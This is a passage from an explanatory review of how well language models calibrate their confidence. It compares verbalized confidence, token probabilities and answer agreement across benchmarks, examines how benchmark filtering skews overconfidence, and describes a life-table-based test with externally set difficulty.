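| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama-3-70B |
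|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 23 | 33 | 27 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 22 | 16 | 17 |
| Three samples combined | 29 | 40 | 34 |
| Ten answers, then an estimated score | 18 | 39 | 25 |
| Estimated score in a separate prompt | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The published averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet are swapped, so the 58.4% reduction in error that the paper attributes to GPT-4o is Claude's. GPT-4o's error fell by about 43%.

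In the last two rows, the model gives a score out of ten, and the main difference is whether it has just answered the questions. Claude's error was 39 points when it had just answered them and 14 when it had not, so for this model, separating the two tasks accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Compared with the usual prompt, the gain was largest on the expert questions, where ECE fell from 37 to 16 points for GPT-4o, from 49 to 16 for Claude and from 43 to 17 for Llama.

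The method worsened calibration on the easiest sets. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right, but its ECE rose from 1.4 points with the usual prompt to 17.1 with the separate one. Claude's rose from 4.2 to 17.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make models underconfident on easy tasks.

It can also do so on hard ones. GPT-4o was given 100 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and 100 from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

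| Question set and prompt | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, usual prompt | 74% | 77% | +3 |
| Natural Questions, separate prompt | 74% | 75% | +1 |
| SimpleQA, usual prompt | 31% | 87% | +56 |
| SimpleQA, separate prompt | 36% | 25% | −11 |

With the usual prompt, GPT-4o was more confident on the set where it did far worse. With the separate prompt, its confidence was 50 points lower on the harder set and its accuracy was 38 points lower, a slope of about 1.3, which is the reverse of a hard-easy effect. GPT-4o therefore had some information about how hard these questions were that the usual prompt did not elicit. (The paper's ECE of 6 points for the separate prompt on SimpleQA must be wrong, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here.)

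Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer takes up most of the model's processing, so it falls back on a typical confidence figure. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offer a more specific mechanism in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed six open-weight models the same possible answer to an MMLU question in two ways, as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence given as a percentage was on average 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and confidence given in words such as "high" or "very low" was 27 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100.

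A separate prompt contains no answer for the model to treat as its own, so this bias could account for much of the drop in confidence. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not split their questions by difficulty. If the bias raises confidence by the same amount for every answer, removing it lowers confidence overall without making it more sensitive to difficulty. That fits the results for Claude and Llama, whose confidence dropped with the separate prompt but still barely varied with difficulty. GPT-4o's confidence also became more sensitive to difficulty, which removing a constant bias can't explain.

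Stated confidence can shift for reasons unrelated to the questions. It rose when Xu and colleagues told the models to estimate as an expert in the subject would and fell when they specified a layman, though accuracy barely changed. With the separate prompt, Claude and Llama were underconfident when playing a person of any race, gender or age group tested.

### Underconfidence on easy sets

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on five existing question sets. BoolQ has true-or-false questions, SciQ has science trivia, SAT-EN has reading comprehension from an American university entrance exam, and LSAT-AR has logic puzzles from the law school entrance exam. In HaluEval, the model reads an answer that the researchers supply and present as the model's own, then gives the probability that the answer is correct. The table shows averages across the 11 models.

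| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Models underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 | 10 of 11 |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 | 10 of 11 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 | 1 of 11 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 | 1 of 11 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 | 0 of 11 |

Michael and colleagues report 88% confidence and 79% accuracy overall. With the five sets weighted equally, the averages are 84% and 77%. Both results depend on how many hard sets the researchers included, and a test with only SciQ and SAT-EN would have shown that models are underconfident.

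Comparisons by difficulty should leave out HaluEval. About half of its supplied answers are deliberately false, so its accuracy of 52% is the share of true answers and would be the same for any model. Overconfidence on HaluEval measures how readily a model accepts a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average confidence of 96%, while OpenAI's o3 gave them 54%.

The other four sets show the expected pattern at the extremes. The underconfidence on SciQ could come from the top of the scale, since a model that gets 96% right has little room to be overconfident. The 12-point underconfidence on SAT-EN is harder to explain that way. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it either, since the models got 12 points more right on SAT-EN than on BoolQ but were 10 points less confident. One possible reason is that the BoolQ prompt required a single probability for the model's answer, while the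 SAT-EN prompt required dividing 100% among four options, which may have led the models to assign some probability to each wrong one. Nobody has tested this by giving the same questions in both formats.

Xu and colleagues found that changing the prompt can turn underconfidence into overconfidence on the same easy set. Llama 3.2 90B got 93.6% of the college biology questions right with each of two prompts. Its mean confidence was 83% (11 points underconfident) when it had to list its best guesses with a probability for each, and 96% (2 points overconfident) when it answered ten questions and then estimated its score.

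A larger comparison found hardly any underconfidence on its easier tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight areas, such as coding, mathematics and understanding people, and divided the tasks into a standard and a hard subset. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–1.

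| Model | Overconfidence, standard tasks | Overconfidence, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | +19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.2 | +34.0 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | +10.8 | +37.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +15.7 | +33.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +25.2 | +49.2 |
| Average of all 12 | +20.5 | +42.4 |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was larger on the hard tasks for all 12 models, by between 12 and 40 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was underconfident on the standard tasks, and only slightly. The sizes are rough because they depend on treating a rating of 8 out of 10 as a stated probability of 80%. Still, the rise from standard to hard tasks is too large and too regular to come from this rescaling alone.

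Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked each model how much effort it had spent on the task, and treated a low rating as a prediction of success. On average, this prediction matched accuracy almost exactly on the standard tasks but was 13 points too high on the hard tasks. The hard-easy effect was smaller than with confidence ratings but did not disappear. As with the separate prompt, changing the question improved the same model's estimate.

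### The same questions, hard for some models and easy for others

Different question sets may differ in ways other than difficulty. LSAT-AR allows a cleaner comparison because the same 86 questions were very hard for seven of the 11 models and very easy for the other four. A typical question gives rules for which students may present reports on which days and asks which schedule obeys them all. Each question has five options, so random guessing gets 20% right on average.

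| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 29% | 67% | +38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 89% | +55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 64% | +29 |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | +50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 90% | +51 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42% | 81% | +39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | +26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 100% | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | +1 |
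| o3 | 97% | 82% | −15 |

The seven low scorers got 37% right on average and were 78% confident. The four high scorers got 96% right and were 94% confident. Accuracy differed by 59 points, but confidence differed by only 16. Luck can't account for the low scorers' overconfidence, because chance typically moves a score on 86 questions by about 5 points, and every low scorer was at least 26 points overconfident.

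Wording and format can't account for it either, since every model saw the same questions. The differences must lie in the models, so the table is limited evidence about the hard-easy effect. It shows that models that can't solve a kind of puzzle report nearly as much confidence as models that can, but not that any one model fails to lower its confidence as questions get harder. A user therefore learns little from a figure of 85% or 90% on such a puzzle unless they already know which group the model belongs to.

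Individual models' confidence also did not drop on the harder set. GPT-4o's mean confidence was 79% on SAT-EN, where it got 93% right, and 86% on LSAT-AR, where it got 36% right. Llama 3.1 70B was also more confident on the LSAT-AR puzzles than on the SAT-EN reading questions, although it did well on the reading questions and got most of the puzzles wrong.

The LSAT-AR results warrant some caution because they rest on only 86 questions. Michael and colleagues started with 230 and kept only those for which all 11 models gave a usable answer. The 144 they dropped may well have been harder or longer than the ones they kept.

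### How researchers choose a hard set

The seven low scores on LSAT-AR came from questions that examiners wrote for human candidates. Many of the hardest benchmarks instead consist of questions that their makers kept because language models got them wrong, so they have the same problem as the quizzes that Gigerenzer and colleagues criticised.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues took their standard tasks from BIG-Bench, a 2022 collection, and their hard subset from newer benchmarks at the limit of what models can do, including competitive programming problems, exam questions in Zulu and Wolof, and questions that require reading very long documents. The six main models got between 27% and 52% of the hard subset right. The researchers didn't use the tested models' own answers to sort questions by difficulty, so chance errors by those models didn't affect which questions counted as hard. But the two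 subsets share few tasks or formats, so the rise in overconfidence could partly reflect the kind of task rather than its difficulty.

About a quarter of the hard subset, 824 of some 3,300 questions, comes from Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published this benchmark in January 2025, with questions written by subject experts. According to Phan and colleagues' paper on the benchmark, candidate questions went to human reviewers only after leading models of the time had failed to answer them correctly.

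Building a benchmark from the questions a model got wrong makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose the model answers 1,000 candidate questions. It gives 30% confidence on 800 of them and gets 240 right, and gives 80% on the other 200 and gets 160 right. The benchmark's makers keep the 600 it got wrong. Its mean confidence on those is 33% and its accuracy is zero, so it appears 33 points overconfident on the finished benchmark, although it was calibrated on the full 1,000. The gap would remain on a new run if the model makes the same mistakes every time, but if the failures were due to chance, the model would get about a third of the 600 right and the gap would disappear.

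Filtering produces the gap in other models only to the extent that they make the same mistakes as the filter models. The effect should therefore be strongest for the filter models and their close relatives and weaker for later models. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, the best models got fewer than 10% of its questions right. Later models have scored far higher, so overconfidence measured on it in 2025 may be a poor guide to how well calibrated current models are.

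The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong official answers, and a model gets 80% of the other 950 right. The filter keeps the 190 the model got wrong and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so faulty questions go from 5% of the candidates to about 21% of the benchmark. A confident correct answer to a faulty question then counts as overconfidence.

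Bhattacharyya and colleagues took their biology and chemistry questions from a cleaned version of the benchmark, because audits had found that about 30% of the original questions in those fields had answers that contradicted published research. They marked responses by exact comparison with the text of the official answers, which they note may be stricter than the original procedure. A correct answer in different words would be marked wrong, which would increase the measured overconfidence.

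SimpleQA has a similar history, since OpenAI mostly kept questions that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. That selection explains GPT-4o's low accuracy there and must account for some of its 56 points of overconfidence. But the usual prompt explains much of its high confidence, because the separate prompt brought its confidence down to 25% on the same questions. The model must therefore have had some signal that they were unusually hard.

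### Difficulty within one kind of question

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the type of question the same and varying something that makes the questions harder. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) did this by testing six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were more overconfident on rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than on common ones such as Python and JavaScript. A language's popularity among programmers is an external measure of difficulty, and the study reports that overconfidence rose with rarity on three separate popularity rankings.

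The study's numbers are less convincing than its plots. Its main correlation tables compare accuracy with the difference between two kinds of confidence, but the hard-easy effect concerns the difference between confidence and accuracy. In these tables, the difference between the two kinds of confidence, labeled "overestimation", rises with performance, which is the opposite of the headline result. The coefficients and p-values for models and for languages are also identical to the last digit, and six models could not produce that p-value. One of the two kinds of confidence can't show underconfidence. The researchers asked each model which of two questions it was surer of, converted the results into a ranking, and stretched the ranking to run from 0 to 1. A model's average on that scale depends on the stretching, so the point where it crosses accuracy is meaningless. The researchers leave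 open whether the pattern is only statistical.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used another way to keep the type of question constant. They automatically generated 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Accuracy when 100% confident | Fall in accuracy per 10-point fall in confidence |
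|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 43% | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 65% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 83% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 80% | 26 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 86% | 28 |

From GPT-3.5 to o1, accuracy rose by 38 points and confidence rose by 1 point. The last two columns come from sorting the answers by confidence. GPT-4o was 20 points overconfident on answers it gave with 100% confidence. On answers it gave with 90% confidence, its accuracy was about 54% based on the fitted line, which makes it 36 points overconfident. Four of the five models were more overconfident on answers they gave with lower confidence.

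This evidence differs from a comparison of benchmarks because sorting answers by confidence keeps luck in the results from creating the pattern. A lucky answer stays in the group where its confidence put it. In a calibrated model, accuracy falls 10 points for every 10-point fall in confidence, and random error in the reported confidence would make it fall by less. A fall of 26 or 28 points therefore means that the confidence figures vary too little to match accuracy. The regression for GPT-4o implies that its confidence was only about 3 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. That small difference still carried information, and stretching it over a wider range would make the figures more accurate.

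People showed the opposite pattern on a sample of 2,000 of the same questions, becoming less overconfident as their confidence fell. They got 66% right and were 70% confident on average, so they were about as accurate as GPT-4o and far better calibrated. They got 81% right when they were certain, much like GPT-4o, but their accuracy fell by only about 5 points for every 10-point fall in confidence. At 50% confidence they got 54% right, which made them slightly underconfident.

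Sun and colleagues call the models' pattern a strong Dunning-Kruger effect and suggest that a model has no sense of what its training data lacked. The data show only that confidence varies too little, which would also happen if models had learned to write figures between 80% and 100% whatever they were asked. People and models were also unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between average human and average model confidence. This is a reason to doubt human ratings as a measure of what models find hard.

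In a second experiment, participants answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Seeing the answer made them 5.6 to 7 points more accurate but raised their confidence by even more. When the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, however, participants became no more accurate, and their overconfidence rose by about 13 points, or 16 if they also saw the model's confidence.

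## Token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers

Stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt. Researchers can instead measure confidence by reading the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, or by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. In most recent models, token probabilities are also overconfident, and more so on harder benchmarks. There is little evidence that they are underconfident on easy ones.

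### Reading confidence from the output layer

Before a model writes each token, its output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher looks at the point where the model is about to write its answer. Suppose the probabilities there are 0.42 for A, 0.06 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.04 for D. The other 0.40 belongs to tokens that aren't answers, such as "The" (0.20) and "Sure" (0.10). Rescaling the four letters to add up to 1 gives:

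confidence in A = 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.04) = 0.70

Without this step the figure would be 42%, which mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about how the reply will begin.

Companies that sell access to a model often reveal only part of this distribution. Michael and colleagues could see only GPT-4o's five most likely tokens and counted any missing letter as zero. In the example, the top five are A, "The", "Sure", C and B, so D counts as zero and confidence in A rises to 0.42 ÷ 0.56, or 75%. Michael and colleagues expected little effect on their results because the missing letters are the least likely ones.

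### When the reasoning has already named the answer

If the model writes out its reasoning first, the output layer gives the probability of each letter after that particular piece of reasoning. The model's overall probability of answering C is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(C) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(C after that reasoning)

Suppose that on a hard question, a model's reasoning reaches C 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model then gives whichever letter it reached. Its overall probability of answering C is 60%, but a researcher who reads the output layer after one piece of reasoning that ended in C will find about 99%. On an easier question, where 95% of the reasoning reaches C, the reading is also about 99%. If 60% and 95% are the model's true chances of being right, the reading is 39 points too high on the hard question and 4 points too high on the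 easy one, so the method produces a hard-easy effect by itself.

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this pattern on three sets of mathematical word problems. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school-level problems, and GSMHard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers. The models reasoned in writing, and the researchers then averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the final number.

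| Model | Question set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | SVAMP | 97.2% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 95.8% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSMHard | 81.0% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SVAMP | 94.3% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 93.8% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSMHard | 70.1% | 29.8 |

Accuracy and ECE add up to about 100 in every row, as they would if confidence were near 100% on every question. The confidence slope is therefore about 0 and the hard-easy coefficient about 1. A model with such uniformly high confidence can't be underconfident even on easy sets, so it shows only the overconfident half of the effect.

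### Agreement between sampled answers

A researcher can recover the uncertainty that the reasoning hides by asking the same question many times. The model has to run at a temperature above zero, so that it chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. If seven of ten answers are C, two are B and one is A, the confidence in C is 70%. If the answers are free text, the researcher first groups those that mean the same thing. This measure estimates the average in the formula above, but it requires ten runs instead of one.

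Agreement between repeated answers measures confidence well only if the model's errors vary from run to run. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had the small model Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. It was right all ten times on 48% of them and wrong all ten times on 36%. If its ten wrong answers to a question were the same, agreement would give 100% confidence in a mistake. Cacioli counted only how many answers were correct, so the data don't show how often this happened. The number of correct answers separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly, but calculating it requires the answer key, which a user doesn't have.

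The largest test of agreement, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven question sets, ranging from factual recall to GPQA's expert questions. Of four ways to measure confidence in a long answer, only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and, in instruction-tuned models, was unrelated to accuracy.

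On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, and the researchers measured agreement among ten such judgments. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time, even on GPQA. Good calibration on these judgments therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model's confidence in its chosen answer falls as far as it should on hard questions.

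Ma and colleagues tested a related method that takes less computation. They kept one written answer fixed, switched off random parts of the network, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens varied. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 15 points on both GSM8K and GSMHard, although its accuracy was 82% on one and 35% on the other. This doesn't show that the method alone removes the hard-easy effect, because the researchers had chosen how much of the network to switch off separately for each set, using 100 questions with known answers. They chose a higher rate for GSMHard than for the other sets in four of the five models, so some of the adjustment to difficulty came from the known answers.

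### Two studies that disagree

For Llama-3-70B, Xu and colleagues also used the probability of the reply's first token as a measure of confidence. The table shows five of their nine sets, with accuracy from the token-probability runs.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, three samples combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 90.7% | 7.7 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
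| High school biology | 87.1% | 5.2 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| High school chemistry | 67.5% | 11.5 | 20.7 | 27.8 |
| Expert biology | 61.4% | 14.2 | 29.9 | 39.5 |
| Expert chemistry | 29.4% | 28.6 | 50.7 | 59.2 |

Token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence on seven of the nine sets and worse on the two easiest. They also followed difficulty more closely. Assuming all the calibration error in chemistry was overconfidence, token confidence fell from 79% on the high school questions to 58% on the expert ones, a confidence slope of about 0.55. Stated confidence fell from about 88% to 81%, a slope of about 0.18.

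The last column is a poor test of agreement because Xu and colleagues report running every model at temperature 0, where repeated answers should be nearly identical. The method adds up the stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer, then divides by the total for all three samples. Three samples that each give C with 80% confidence score 240 ÷ 240, or 100%, so most questions would score near 100% whatever their difficulty.

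Michael and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, leaving out HaluEval. Token probabilities were mostly higher, and their ECE was similar but somewhat worse in most cases. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Katherine Tian and others had already reported in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models.

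The results may conflict because only one of the studies had the model reason before answering. Xu and colleagues measured the probability of the first token, before the model had written anything. Michael and colleagues' prompts made the model write its reasoning before the answer, so the letter's probability would have been close to 100% whenever the reasoning had settled on it. For GPT-4o, probabilities near 100% would raise overconfidence on the LSAT-AR logic puzzles from 50 points to 64. On the SAT-EN reading questions, they would replace 14 points of underconfidence with 7 points of overconfidence. Michael and colleagues treat this effect as a flaw in the comparison, which they had planned before seeing the data. The explanation is likely but untested, because neither study measured the letter's probability both with and without reasoning, and the two used different questions and different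 Llama versions.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The early evidence that token probabilities are well calibrated came mainly from base models, which are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text and have not yet been tuned to follow instructions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported good calibration when the answer options appeared in the question, and no obvious link between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task. Under a strong hard-easy effect, calibration error would have grown as accuracy fell.

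Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. Tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by about 16 points. Gemma 3 4B was the most extreme case.

| Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49% | 6 |
| Tuned, in chat format | 58% | 42 |

The tuned model's accuracy and ECE again add up to 100. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not split the questions by difficulty, but a model whose confidence is near 100% on every question will be more overconfident on the harder half of any split. The base model answered fewer questions correctly but was far better calibrated, so its confidence must have been much lower.

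Müller and colleagues come closest to breaking results down by difficulty. They measured the probabilities that base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave to answer letters on four benchmarks, and found much higher ECE on GSM8K and GPQA than on the factual questions of MMLU. Most tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter, and Müller and colleagues point out that ECE then mostly reflects accuracy. For these models, the rise in ECE from MMLU to GPQA means that their accuracy fell while their confidence stayed the same.

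Results varied among reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral usually settled on one option early, and nearly all the probability went to that option's letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options at length, and their probabilities stayed spread out. This seems to conflict with the near-100% readings that Ma and colleagues got from Qwen3, but they studied worked calculations that ended in a number. A finished calculation leaves less room for a second answer than a discussion of four options does.

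Answers given with the same confidence can also differ in accuracy between benchmarks in two languages. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a Qwen model was more than 99% confident on 69% of the English questions and got 66% of those right. It was that confident less often on the Arabic benchmark, on 55% of the questions, but got only 52% of those right. The raw probabilities were overconfident for both models tested and in both languages.

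### Underconfidence on easy questions

None of these studies clearly shows token probabilities falling below accuracy on easy questions. Most report ECE, which doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. On college biology, for example, Llama-3-70B's error of 7.7 points could mean an average confidence of 98%, above its accuracy, or 83%, below it.

The clearest sign of underconfidence comes from a different calculation by Ma and colleagues, who multiplied the probabilities of all n tokens in the response and took the nth root so that long responses wouldn't score lower just for being long. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, this gave an ECE of 3.3 points on SVAMP, 1.8 on GSM8K and 12.8 on GSMHard. The error on SVAMP must be mostly underconfidence, because accuracy there was 97.2% and confidence can't exceed 100%. All three results fit a mean confidence of about 94% on every set, which would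 be about 3 points too low on the easiest and 13 points too high on the hardest. Llama 3.1 8B was probably underconfident by more than 10 points on both easy sets.

This is weak support for a human-like hard-easy effect. The calculation measures how predictable the wording of the response was, which need not match the chance that the answer is correct. If the resulting figure is nearly constant, the model will appear underconfident on any easy set where its accuracy is higher than that figure.

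A correction fitted to hard questions can make a model underconfident on easy ones. Ma and colleagues used GSMHard to fit a curve that converts Qwen3-4B-Instruct's token probabilities into accurate ones, then applied the curve to the easier GSM8K. Expected calibration error on GSM8K rose from 6 points to about 30. The model gets 70% of GSMHard right, so the curve has to lower probabilities near 100% to about 70% on average. That is much too low for GSM8K, where the model gets 94% right. Applying a curve fitted on GSM8K to GSMHard reduced the error.

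### Whether the number expresses belief

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that researchers shouldn't expect token probabilities to match accuracy. In their example, a model has to predict the next toss of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best policy is to say "heads" every time, so a model trained to be right should give the word a probability of 100%, even though it will be right only 60% of the time. The same policy is best for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. A researcher who treats the token probability as confidence would find 40 points of overconfidence on the hard coin and 5 on the easy one, even though the model predicts both as well as possible.

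Wagner and Abend call it a category error to read token probabilities as confidence, because the probability of giving an answer differs from the probability that the answer is right. The problem also applies to base models, which learn how often people write things. Earlier work found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability, since a model that is 60% confident can answer that request accurately by saying 60%. They accept that models often state probabilities badly, but think better training can fix this.

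Tuned models' token probabilities can still help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, even if they drift towards 100%. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.5%, Llama 3 70B 81.7% and the weakest model, Falcon 7B, 51.8%. More accurate models had higher scores but were no better calibrated.

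Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that assigns confidence 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. These scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the model's mean confidence is 0.8 + 0.1 × accuracy, which gives a confidence slope of 0.1 and a hard-easy coefficient of 0.9. On a set where it gets 30% right, its mean confidence is 83%, so it is overconfident by 53 percentage points. A user who knew what the two values meant could correct every score, so a model can show a large hard-easy effect even when its confidence fully identifies its wrong answers.

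Real models have much less information than that. Plaut and colleagues also calculated AUROC within each benchmark, so their scores don't show whether confidence is lower on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. It may not be, since the whole-response figures for Qwen3-8B-Thinking stayed near 94% on all three sets.

Token probabilities can still carry information that a model's stated confidence lacks. In Cacioli's experiment, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 55%. The spread of its probability over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 70%. For a small model like this one, stated confidence, which Wagner and Abend recommend on principle, would currently give a user less warning of a wrong answer than token probabilities, which they reject.

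## An experiment that sets difficulty from outside: predicting lifespans

Mortality records give the chance that a man will die at each age, though nobody can say when a particular man will die. Researchers can check a stated probability against that chance, much as they could with a coin toss, without counting right and wrong answers. Michael and colleagues used these records to build LifeEval, a set of 808 questions whose difficulty is known before any model answers them.

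Each question gives a person's sex, an age the person has reached, and a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within the radius. The number of questions is consistent with one for each combination of sex, radius and starting age from 0 to 100. The subject, wording and answer format stay the same, so differences in overconfidence between questions can't come from a change of benchmark.

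### From a life table to a true probability

The true probabilities come from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which the US agency compiles from deaths in a single year, in this case 2022. For each sex and age it gives the chance of dying within a year and the number of people still alive out of 100,000 born. If a model guesses age k for someone who has reached age a, its chance of being within r years is

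P(within r years) = sum of Sᵢ × qᵢ over every age i from k − r to k + r

Here qᵢ is the chance that a person who reaches age i dies before the next birthday. Sᵢ is the chance that a person who has reached age a also reaches age i, which is the product of the chances of surviving each year in between:

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

The sample question that Michael and colleagues print concerns an American man who has lived at least 25 years, with a radius of 5 years. Their sample answer is 78, with 35% confidence. It is correct if the man dies at any age from 73 to 83. For age 78 alone, 53,125 of the 97,963 men alive at 25 get that far, so S is 0.542. The chance of dying at that age is 0.0498, and the product is 0.027. Adding the eleven products for ages 73 to 83 gives 29.4%. There is a shortcut, because the sum simply counts the men who die between their 73rd and 84th birthdays:

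(64,379 alive at 73 − 35,557 alive at 84) ÷ 97,963 alive at 25 = 0.294

The sample answer is therefore about 6 points overconfident.

A 25-year-old man lives to 76 on average, but early deaths pull that average down, and more men die at 85 or 86 than at any other age. The 11-year range with the most deaths is 80 to 90, so the best guess was 85, with a 34.7% chance of being right. Michael and colleagues call this chance the maximum achievable score and define difficulty as 1 minus that score, or 0.65 for this question. The same calculation gives the following figures for the other radii.

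| Radius | Best guess | Best achievable chance | Difficulty | Chance if the guess is 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 85 | 9.9% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| 5 years | 85 | 34.7% | 0.65 | 29.4% |
| 10 years | 83 | 58.8% | 0.41 | 54.7% |
| 20 years | 77 | 86.0% | 0.14 | 85.8% |

Difficulty also depends on the starting age. With a radius of 1 year, the best achievable chance of being right is 9.9% for a man of 25, 20% for a man of 80 and 80% for a man of 100, who is unlikely to live many more years. Difficulty therefore varies smoothly across the 808 questions.

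None of this uses the tested model's answers, so difficulty is external as defined earlier. The scores also exclude luck. Michael and colleagues had originally planned to mark each guess right or wrong, but instead scored it by its true chance of success, so the guess of 78 earns 0.294. A model that always stated exactly this chance would have zero overconfidence on every question and a hard-easy coefficient of zero. On a test marked right or wrong and sorted by the model's own results, the same model could have shown a coefficient close to 1.

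### Confidence rises with the radius, but too slowly

Averaged over the 11 models, stated confidence was 34.2% at the 1-year radius, where the true chance was 9.6%. At the 20-year radius, stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The models were 25 points overconfident on the hardest questions and 12 points underconfident on the easiest, so both halves of the hard-easy effect appeared within one kind of question. Between the two radii, the true chance rose by 82 points and confidence rose by 46, which gives a confidence slope of 0.56.

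Reports can't go below 0% or above 100%, but this limit explains little of the overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a model's reports are off by 14 points in either direction, the typical error that Juslin and colleagues estimated for people. With a true chance of 10%, the model would report 0% or 24%, which average 12%. With a true chance of 92%, it would report 78% or 100%, which average 89%. The limit would therefore account for 2 of the 25 points of overconfidence and 3 of the 12 points of underconfidence.

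The 9.6% figure is slightly odd because, by the formula above, the best guess has a 9.7% chance of being right even on the hardest possible question, which is about a newborn boy with a 1-year radius. Either the models made poor guesses on many 1-year questions, or the scoring counted two years of deaths where the formula counts three. In the second case, the true figure would be about 14%, and the models would still be 20 points overconfident.

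Michael and colleagues divided the models into five that their developers market as reasoning models and six chat models.

| Model | Group | True chance of its guesses | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | +2.8 | 0.053 |
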